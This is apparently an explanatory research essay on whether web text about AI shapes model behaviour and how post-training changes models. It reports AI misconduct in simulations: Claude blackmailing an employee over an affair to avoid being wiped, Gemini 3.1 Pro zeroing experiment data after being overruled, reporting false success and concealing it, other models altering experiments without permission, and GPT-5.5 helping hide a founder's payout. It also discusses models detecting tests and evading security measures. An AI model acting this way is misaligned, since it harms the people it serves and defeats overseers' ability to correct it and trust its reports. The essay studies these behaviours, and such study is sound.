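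All the versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO on data from Olmo 3. The ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. The difference made in pretraining therefore persisted through this kind of post-training. The safety examples in the Olmo 3 data mostly concern harmful requests from users, while the test is about deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training aimed at those problems might well have narrowed the gap. The team also did no reinforcement learning, which commercial developers now use heavily.

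Good examples added at the very end worked about as well after post-training as good examples throughout, with about a tenth of the synthetic text. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining. However, the average score on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points.

Adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than adding documents about high-stakes choices. Those documents closely resembled the test, which may explain some of their advantage.

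### When bad examples led to a better model

After post-training, the model trained on examples of bad AI behavior throughout chose the misaligned action on 21% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Of all the results, this is the hardest to explain if training on text about bad AI simply makes a model bad.

Tice and colleagues suggest that, as Li and colleagues proposed for their 4chan result, bad behavior may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But the models trained on bad examples only late in training ended up worse than the ordinary one, at 42–43%. The version with bad examples only in midtraining had the same midtraining data as the version with bad examples throughout, so adding 5 billion more tokens of bad examples earlier in training seems to have halved the final rate. Perhaps a model needs a lot of such text before it represents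 misalignment clearly enough for post-training to remove it.

The content of the documents may also have helped. Each one explained why the AI had rejected the other option, so even a document about a treacherous AI described the honest choice. A model could learn from it how both kinds of AI would act, and post-training might then favour the honest kind.

Chance is another possible explanation, since the team trained each version only once. The reported margins of error cover differences in how the questions were worded, not differences between training runs. The misalignment rate of the model with bad examples throughout also fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before post-training began. The share of bad examples in its data had not changed, and the researchers found no error in their set-up that would explain the drop.

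There is more evidence that bad examples cause harm when they are added late in training. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment that added a different set of bad documents only in midtraining. With no system prompt, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model. This result is probably the more relevant one for a developer choosing midtraining data, though an ordinary corpus doesn't contain thousands of documents on each test question.

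### What two-option questions can measure

A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. The ordinary base model's 45% is close to that, so it is weak evidence that the model is inclined to misbehave. The rise to 51% could mean the model had become slightly worse at following the questions. Guessing can't explain the 67% and 73% rates after late bad examples, or the single-digit rates after good ones.

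The comparison between the ordinary and filtered models needs particular care. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which moves such a model's score towards 50%. The ordinary model also came from an earlier project's pretraining run, so the two models may differ in more than their exposure to text about AI.

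A capable model can also easily produce a low score. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Since it can recognise both answers and give either one depending on the prompt, its choice is weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and a long task.

A model can also do well without special documents about good AI. Olmo 2 7B, a similar-sized model from the Allen Institute, chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the article questions after its own post-training, slightly less than the 9.3% for the model given good examples throughout. Olmo's much stronger performance on general tests may partly explain this. The experiment shows that text about AI can change a small model's answers, but not that this text is the main influence on how a finished assistant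 behaves.

### Why did Claude blackmail people in tests?

Anthropic faced the same question with its own models. In 2025, it published a set of simulations in which an AI agent at a fictional company faces an ethical dilemma. In the best-known version, the agent reads in the company's emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers.

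Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations in the longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded this sort of behavior. Training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, in which case the model would fall back on patterns of AI behavior it had learned in pretraining. They think this last explanation, which they call reverting to the pretraining prior, largely accounts for the behavior.

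They point out that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas the blackmail test gave the model tools, a goal and a set of emails. They argue that Claude treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as the AI in such a story would. This explanation is close to the persona selection model, with another character replacing the Assistant when post-training hasn't covered the situation.

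In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", which supports the idea of a gap. Safety training seems to have tied good behavior partly to a character named Claude. The model still misbehaved fairly often under that name.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a similar divide in other Anthropic research, by MacDiarmid et al. (2025). Standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well on chat-like prompts but not on tasks where it acted as an agent. This supports the claim that the effects of chat training can fail to carry over to other settings. But because the model had become misaligned during training, the result doesn't show what determines behavior in those settings when chat training doesn't.

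### Training Claude on better stories

If Claude was falling back on its expectations of AI, new documents should be able to change those expectations. Kutasov and colleagues generated fictional stories about admirable AIs and text about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on these documents and then on ordinary chat transcripts. With a large set of such documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

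Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and narrated how the AI set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. None were about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Fiction therefore worked better here than in the Geodesic experiment. The Claude models were more capable, and the stories explained the character's reasons at length, but neither team tested whether those differences matter.

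Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations. They first used about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This only reduced the average rate of misbehavior across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

Three million tokens of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave careful advice produced the same rate, about 1%, as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The conversations also gave better results in a broader audit. The quality of the answers was crucial, since the rate was 19% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

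The benefits of the documents also lasted through reinforcement learning, a stage the Geodesic experiment didn't include. The team compared versions of a smaller model with and without the documents, and those with them kept their lead as training continued. But the team used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, so we can't tell whether long training on coding or business tasks would wear the benefits away.

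According to the public summary, no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 on has resorted to blackmail in this test. The result means less for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained them on scenarios resembling the test. In very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, the first Claude model to get the newer training.

### Was science fiction the source?

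Anthropic's experiments measured the effect of adding documents, and they are good evidence that text about AI can change how a model acts. Anthropic inferred where the blackmail came from, writing in its technical post that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations of AI from science fiction. A direct test would be to pretrain a comparable model without that fiction and see whether it blackmailed anyone less often.

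The success of a remedy doesn't show what caused the problem. Conversations about users' ethical dilemmas also reduced misbehavior, but that doesn't show that Claude blackmailed people because the web contains too little ethical advice. Good stories might likewise outweigh a tendency that came from somewhere else.

The case against the other two explanations also has a weak point. Kutasov and colleagues argue that if post-training had caused the behavior, more post-training should have made the model worse, but in their runs the model improved. Those runs used harmlessness tasks, which they describe as the most likely to help, so the result is weak evidence on whether training for other abilities, such as completing long tasks, contributed to the blackmail.

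In the Geodesic experiment, which comes closer to the missing test, filtering out text about AI reduced misaligned answers. But the filter removed news, software documentation and safety research as well as fiction, and the models only answered two-option questions. The result makes Anthropic's account more plausible but doesn't confirm it for Claude.

Public accounts left out much of this uncertainty. Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the "original source" of the behavior was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* also quotes the next part of the statement, in which Anthropic said that its post-training at the time made the behavior neither worse nor better. Leistner's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*,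 presents Anthropic's belief about the source as a statement that the stories were responsible.

Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of blaming the internet for its own model's behavior. The criticism is partly fair. Even by Anthropic's account, web text supplied the expectation, but Anthropic chose the training data and left the gap in safety training. In its technical post, Anthropic is fairly open about that gap and mostly describes what it changed in its own training.

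### Other explanations and objections

The blackmail scenario reads like a thriller. It includes a secret affair and a deadline, and the affair matters to the plot mainly if someone uses it. A model might continue with blackmail because stories with these elements usually do, whether the main character is an AI or a human. The model would still be reverting to something it learned in pretraining, but removing fiction about evil AI would do little to prevent it. Researchers could test this idea by giving a human character the same emails and the same threat of dismissal, then asking the model to continue the story.

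Self-preservation also doesn't require fictional examples. In the comments on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, one commenter objected that Turner had used a passage about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, as an example of training text that influenced a model. The commenter pointed out that the next most influential passage suggested the model could understand self-preservation without fiction. A science-fiction writer who replied to Transformer argued more broadly that staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would have reason to seek both regardless of what it had read.

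Another commenter on Turner's post, Raemon, thought the text might affect the first slightly superhuman systems but expected more capable ones to rediscover the same strategies. Turner replied that this misses the point, because his concern is what a model tends to do, not what it can find out. The two views are compatible, since the effect could matter less as AI improves and still be worth addressing in the systems developers use now, especially if those systems help to build their successors.

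*Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher who guessed that AI-risk writing has only a small effect on a model's persona, worries the problem may become far worse once models identify as superhuman AIs. His reason is that people have written much darker things about superhuman AIs than about chatbots. A model might associate good behavior with helpful chatbots but not with a superintelligence. The Geodesic questions described the models only as AI assistants, so they don't test this.

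Some people take the hypothesis as a reason to stop writing about AI risk. Readers had told AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, not to discuss the danger in case it came true. The group responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. Turner doesn't support such silence either, and added a note to his own post asking developers to change how they train AI rather than asking people to change what they discuss. Self-censorship by a few writers would hardly alter a corpus of trillions of tokens, and would make it harder to discover whether the training text was dangerous.

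A separate argument for filtering is that descriptions of how researchers monitor and test models can help a model evade those checks. Transformer cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that it was being tested less than 10% of the time on some evaluations, and Sonnet 4.5 more than 80%. Redwood thought the likely cause was exposure to such evaluations during training. Alek Westover of Redwood argues that a model without this information would have to work out for itself how to get round security measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. Training a model on good stories about AI wouldn't remove that knowledge, so a developer might need to filter as well.

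### Failures that remained in summer 2026

Newer models had stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's test, but they still failed in other ways. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for such failures in models from six developers. They found agents secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later results, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

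In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main research agent on a project to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini objected, but the project lead overruled it. Gemini then replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the run would appear to succeed while changing nothing, and reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly about changes missing from the summary.

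Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised change once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. But most of those ten often blocked or altered the experiment without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 runs and Opus 4.7 in two. Anthropic had trained both with its newer methods, so a model can score perfectly on the blackmail test and still override the people it works for.

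Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They deliberately looked for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model might fail a different version. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show that suspicion of a test caused the sabotage.

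The fraud case fits the science-fiction explanation less well. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a founder who was closing a startup. It sent 11 investors a notice with a payout figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved, wrote a reply that left out a $35,000 transfer to the founder, and deleted the transfer from a spreadsheet when asked. It refused only when the founder wanted it to rewrite the board minutes. In other runs it recognised the fraud and refused to send the notice, or warned the lawyer and investors without telling the founder. When it helped hide the payment because the founder asked, it behaved more like an obliging employee than like HAL 9000, so stories about kinder computers may do little to prevent this behaviour.

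## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Tests of blackmail and sabotage measure what a model does after post-training. They can't show whether post-training removed a behavior the model had learned from the web or only made it rarer. To find out, researchers have to look at the model's probabilities, activations and weights.

### What removal and concealment would look like

Suppose a base model has learned to write insults from forum quarrels. If post-training removed this behavior, insults should be very unlikely after any prompt, including the first half of a furious thread. If post-training only made the behavior less common and the model can still produce it, insults should be rarer everywhere but still most likely in the same contexts as before.

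Inside the network, removal would destroy the patterns that produce insults or cut their connection to the output. Concealment would leave those patterns intact and able to produce insults, but ordinary prompts would no longer activate them. A probe that only detects toxicity in the activations can't show which of the two happened.

If fine-tuning removes a model's tendency to insult people, it should change the weights that produce insulting words, and relearning the behavior should take about as long as learning it did. If fine-tuning only conceals the tendency, those weights would barely change and the behavior would return quickly with retraining. The size of the change in the weights is weak evidence by itself, though, since tiny changes to millions of weights can add up to a large change in behavior.

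### What preference training aims for

The mathematics of preference training predicts something close to concealment. Developers want answers that score well, but they usually also penalise the model for moving far from where it started, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard objective. For a prompt x, training looks for the distribution π over replies y that maximises

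Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β D(π‖π_base)

Here r(x,y) is the reward for a reply, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in the pretraining loss, and β sets the price of moving away from the base model. Writing out D and collecting the terms turns the objective into

−β D(π‖π*) + β log Z(x)

where

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it doesn't depend on π. Since D is smallest when its two distributions are identical, the objective is highest when π equals π*. DPO aims for the same optimum because it defines the reward by rearranging this equation.

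The best distribution is therefore the base model's own distribution, with each reply multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. If there are only two possible replies, one insulting and one polite, the formula becomes

new odds of an insult = old odds × exp(−reward gap ÷ β)

Suppose the polite reply scores 2 points higher than the insult and β is 0.5. Training then divides the odds of the insult by e⁴, or about 55. If the base model gave the insult a probability of 10%, its odds fall from 1:9 to about 1:490, a probability of 0.2%. But if the prompt is the end of a vicious thread and the base model gave the insult a probability of 99%, its odds fall from 99:1 to about 1.8:1, so the insult is still the more likely reply, at 64%.

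A developer who tested this model on ordinary questions would see about one insult in 500 replies and might conclude that the training had worked. To bring the insult rate in the vicious thread down to 0.2% as well, the developer would need a reward gap of 5.4 instead of 2, or a β of 0.19 instead of 0.5.

In this formula, no finite reward can change a reply's probability from positive to zero or from zero to positive. Two replies with the same reward also keep the same odds relative to each other. Which of them the model is more likely to write still depends on the mixture of authors it learned in pretraining.

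"Base" in the formula means the model that preference training starts from. This is usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty and can move the model much further from what it learned in pretraining.

### When the formula fails

The example assumes the same reward gap in both contexts. A reward model might penalise an insult more heavily in a hostile thread, which would lower the 64%. The gap could also be smaller if people never compared replies to such threads, because the reward model would have to extrapolate from other contexts.

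The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, which real training may never reach. Ye (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, finds that the result of DPO depends heavily on the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues varied β and measured how far models' opinions moved. A smaller β led to larger changes with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, as the formula predicts, but to smaller changes with DPO. The DPO runs therefore probably hadn't reached the optimum.

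The formula is least useful for long reinforcement learning with little or no penalty. If β is 0.05, the same reward gap divides the odds by more than 10¹⁷, so it hardly matters whether the insult's probability under the base model was 10% or 99%. With no penalty, training can keep pushing the model towards the highest-scoring reply, as long as the model sometimes produces it. This could nearly eliminate insults, but only if the reward scored them lower than other replies. A run that scores only mathematics does not train the model to stop insulting people.

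### How DPO made GPT-2 less abusive

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO. GPT-2 medium is a small model from 2019 with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The neuron compares its key with the network's current representation of the text. If they match well, it adds its value to that representation, which makes certain words more likely.

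To find the neurons that promote abusive language, the team trained a probe on about 562,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. The probe correctly classified about 94% of the comments held back for testing. The team then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest in direction to the probe's. Some of these neurons promote swear words or sexual terms. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

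These neurons help cause toxic output. The team gave the model 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extreme abuse and scored the toxicity of its continuations with Perspective. Subtracting the value of a single neuron from the last layer lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305.

The team then used DPO to train the model on pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, one continuation was ordinary and the researchers had steered the other towards toxicity. After about 6,000 pairs, the average toxicity score fell to 0.208. Perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3, so the model still wrote about as well as before.

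After fine-tuning, the abusive neurons were still there, with almost the same keys and values. The rest of the model had barely changed either, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But the abusive neurons were much less active. Small changes in earlier layers had added up to a fairly consistent shift in the representation, called an offset, which moved it away from the abusive neurons' keys so that it no longer matched them as well.

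Much of the offset came from inactive neurons. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero, so it still adds a tiny, reversed copy of its value. DPO shifted thousands of these values slightly in the direction opposite to the offset, and the negative activations reversed those shifts. Each neuron barely changed because the change was spread so widely, which may be why the model's general writing hardly suffered. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model encourages such small, widespread changes.

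The model's choice of words is also consistent with concealment. After "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word, while the trained model's was "work". The swear word was still among the trained model's five most likely choices, and the same was true in the paper's other two examples.

*MetaSteer* (2026) likewise treats DPO as adding roughly one fixed direction to the model's final representation, while noting that this is an approximation. The approximation connects the offset to the formula for preference training. At the last step of a language model, the gap between the log-probabilities of two tokens A and B is a dot product:

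log p(A) − log p(B) = h · v

The vector h is the final representation, and v depends only on the two tokens. If training adds the same offset d to h in every context, the gap changes by d · v and the odds change by the same factor in every context. The formula predicts this constant factor when the reward gap is equal, so a swear word that was nearly certain before training can remain likely afterwards.

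### The toxic neurons are only part of it

Turning down the abusive neurons explained only a small part of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

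Most of the reduction came from small shifts spread across all the neurons of this type. In each model, slightly more than half of them pushed the representation less towards toxicity after DPO, and the rest pushed it more, so the net effect was a moderate drop. DPO also made some neurons more active because their values point away from toxic language. When the team copied only the shifts that reduced toxicity into the original models, GPT-2 and Mistral became less toxic than their DPO versions, and Llama and Gemma came close to theirs.

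Yang and colleagues therefore correct the explanation of how DPO works, but they confirm that it leaves the toxic neurons in place. After DPO, the neurons' values in their models had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. Both studies used short DPO runs, and every trained model was still fairly abusive when provoked, with average toxicity scores of about 0.2. Commercial assistants get far more training on more varied examples, which might change more inside the model.

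The change in a model's activations after fine-tuning can also help researchers work out what the model was trained on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that simple tools can identify the subject of narrow training data from this change.

### Do models spring back?

If post-training leaves most of a model unchanged, its effects might be easy to lose. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return towards their pretraining behavior when trained further, a property they call elasticity.

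Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity can't fit every dataset perfectly, and it does best overall by favouring the largest. Under certain assumptions about the data, they derive that a disturbance affects the model's fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

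dataset size × change in fit = constant

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less when the pair is pulled. If the pretraining corpus is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, a disturbance should damage what the model learned in post-training 10,000 times as much as what it learned in pretraining.

The team tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretraining behavior is harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saved each model at three points and collected answers from each saved version. They then moved earlier versions forward by training them on later versions' answers, and moved later versions back by training them on earlier versions' answers. Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences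 were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different training data, so going back could have given a lower loss without any elasticity if the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

The other prediction, rebound, is that a model should revert faster the more post-training it has had. The researchers trained models to write positive film reviews, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on a smaller number of negative reviews. Models with more positive training started more positive but lost that positivity faster, and ended up more negative than the others. A similar test on safety showed the same pattern. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

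Surprisingly, the most positive models ended up the most negative, and elasticity is one explanation. But the second round of training taught the models to write negative reviews, whereas a base model would write a mixture. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, so they might change faster in any direction. A better test would follow the positive training with neutral text, such as cookery articles, and check whether the reviews drifted back towards the base model's mixture. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment because of the cost.

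Whether or not the theory is right, further training can weaken a model's learned politeness and caution (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this fragility to elasticity, on the grounds that pretraining corpora are so much larger than alignment datasets. But this explanation is based only on how much text a model has seen, not on when the model saw it.

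### The last text before post-training

The order of the training text can matter a great deal, at least in small models. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model early in its pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on a different set of 500 million tokens. Two of the sets were web pages, and the others were mathematics, synthetic educational text, writing about values and how AI should behave, and safety text. The safety text described harmful requests and gave unsafe draft answers, followed by criticisms or revisions of those answers.

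All six copies went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. At that point they behaved almost identically. The same DPO on general preferences for helpful answers then made them refuse less often. The refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on ordinary web text just before fine-tuning, and by 24 in the copy trained on safety text.

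The same difference appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 17 points and the safety-text copy's by only 6. The arithmetic training neither rewarded nor punished refusals, so the two copies, which had behaved alike beforehand, must have differed internally in some way that the earlier tests missed.

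The order of the training text mattered as well as its content. The team gave two more copies of the model the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 21 points across three tests when the safety text came last, compared with 36 when it came first. The elasticity theorem depends only on the sizes of the datasets, so it can't explain this result. Documents added late in training had also had strong effects in the Geodesic experiments on text about AI.

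The safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier rated the two copies' answers about equally harmful. It had kept more of its tendency to refuse, which doesn't mean it was better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The effect may also disappear at realistic scales. In a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, it was about 9 points when the safety text was 1% as large as the earlier training data, 3 points at 0.1%, and half a point at about 0.01%. Olmo 3's midtraining stage is about 1.7% as large as its main pretraining run, so a developer could probably reach the range where the effect was clear, but only by devoting much of that stage to safety text.

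### When do a model's opinions form?

Supervised fine-tuning seems to affect a model's opinions more than any other stage of post-training. Bhatia and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real conversations between people and an OpenAI chatbot) and Alpaca (synthetic instructions and answers). At regular intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

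Models' opinions changed early in fine-tuning and moved towards those in the dataset. Fine-tuning Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach opinions about immigration, but when the researchers classified the relevant examples the same way as the model's answers, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

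Preference training on two standard datasets had much less effect, whether the team used PPO, DPO or a related method called SimPO. On climate change, though, PPO increased the supportive share by 20 points and SimPO by 27, more than Alpaca had changed it on immigration. Most of the other changes Bhatia and colleagues list were smaller, but their description of the effect as minimal to none is too strong.

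They suspected the data was the reason, because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in style and length but express similar opinions. To test this, they had a larger language model write 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When DPO was used to train the model to prefer support for immigration, which the fine-tuned model already leaned towards, the share of supportive answers rose by 53 points. When DPO was used to train it to prefer opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards opposing immigration. PPO barely changed the model's position in either case.

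The formula for preference training predicts this kind of anchoring, because each reply starts from the probability that supervised fine-tuning gave it. Developers who want to change an opinion with preference training need pairs of replies that disagree about it, and a penalty small enough to let the model move away from its fine-tuned starting point. The study provides less evidence about where the opinions first came from, because it didn't vary the pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found with Olmo 3 that a base model can already lean the same way as the assistant later trained from it, but more weakly.

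The pattern also seems to hold for safety in at least one commercial model family. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The results were very similar on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, opportunities to cheat on a coding task and a sample of 50,000 real user prompts. The researchers had not expected this, and they warn that it may not apply to other developers' models or to later Gemini models.

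Reinforcement learning may still matter, because fine-tuning examples written by an earlier model could pass on habits that model learned through reinforcement learning. Unwanted traits can also be hard to filter out. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in the Kyle scenario.

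### Is alignment superficial?

A small amount of fine-tuning can set a model's manner quickly, perhaps because the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format and style to use with people.

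"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this idea by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and the researchers. They also included 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum, which the researchers chose by hand because the most popular Reddit answers tend to be jokes. People judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with RLHF in 65%.

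The evidence on safety was much weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model how to refuse a toxic or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. The training taught the model to write like an assistant but did not make it reliable.

Critics pointed out that "knowledge" and "superficial" had no exact meaning in the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with something measurable. For a task T, a target score δ and a model θ, they define

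C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : P scores at least δ on T using θ }

P is a program that can use the model. Its length includes any examples, prompts or extra weights it supplies, but not the model itself. The hypothesis is that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the team looked for short ones that work.

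Without adaptation, Olmo 3 32B solved fewer than 30% of a set of school maths problems, but adapting it with a program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised this to 72%. No program tested got a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B, which had no prior training, above 1.1%, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. This suggests that most of what the task required came from pretraining.

Post-training made that ability much easier to use. Getting the best maths score from the pretrained Olmo 3 7B required a program of about 625 kilobytes. After post-training, increasing the program's size beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. Post-training also raised the best scores, from 58% to 83% for another model, SmolLM3, so it seems to have added ability as well. Some of this gain may come from training examples for the same test, which were in both models' post-training data.

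*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't determine whether a behavior is new. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model things it would never have produced, if the examples are good enough. When reinforcement learning strongly penalizes moving away from the base model, it may only amplify what that model could already do, as the formula for preference training would suggest. A weaker penalty leaves more room for new behavior, and the small models that seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch may be an example.

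Politeness appears to need less change to the model than mathematics does. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) took the base versions of Llama 2 and trained only the output layer, which turns the final representation into token probabilities, to imitate the official chat versions.

| Version of Llama 2 | Toxicity score on ToxiGen | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
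|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 0.77 | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base with new output layer | 0.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 0.00 | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 0.85 | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base with new output layer | 0.00 | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 0.00 | 32.4% | 71% |

The new output layer reduced the toxicity score to zero, as in the chat versions, but produced only part of their improvement in maths. In a bakery problem, the adjusted model set out the costs step by step, as the chat model did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694.

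Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that an ability can be superficial even if changing the output layer alone can't produce it, and they found shorter programs that did better at maths. Their objection doesn't affect the toxicity result. Meta's chat models may have become polite in some other way, but the adjusted models stopped producing toxic replies on this test even though every layer below the output was unchanged from the base model and kept everything it had learned from the web.

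## Does the underlying distribution show through in polite models?

Researchers have found that indirect questions can reveal prejudice in polite models that direct questions don't, and that a little training on a narrow task can make these models hostile on other subjects. This suggests that post-training doesn't remove everything a model learned from the worst of its corpus, although some of the prejudice and hostility may come from something other than web text.

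### Judging people by their dialect

Linguists study prejudice about speech by playing listeners the same message in two dialects and asking what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this method for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One began "I be so happy when I wake up", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says this tends to be", and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent". They did the same with unpaired tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

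The team tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives came from surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five that people chose most often for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

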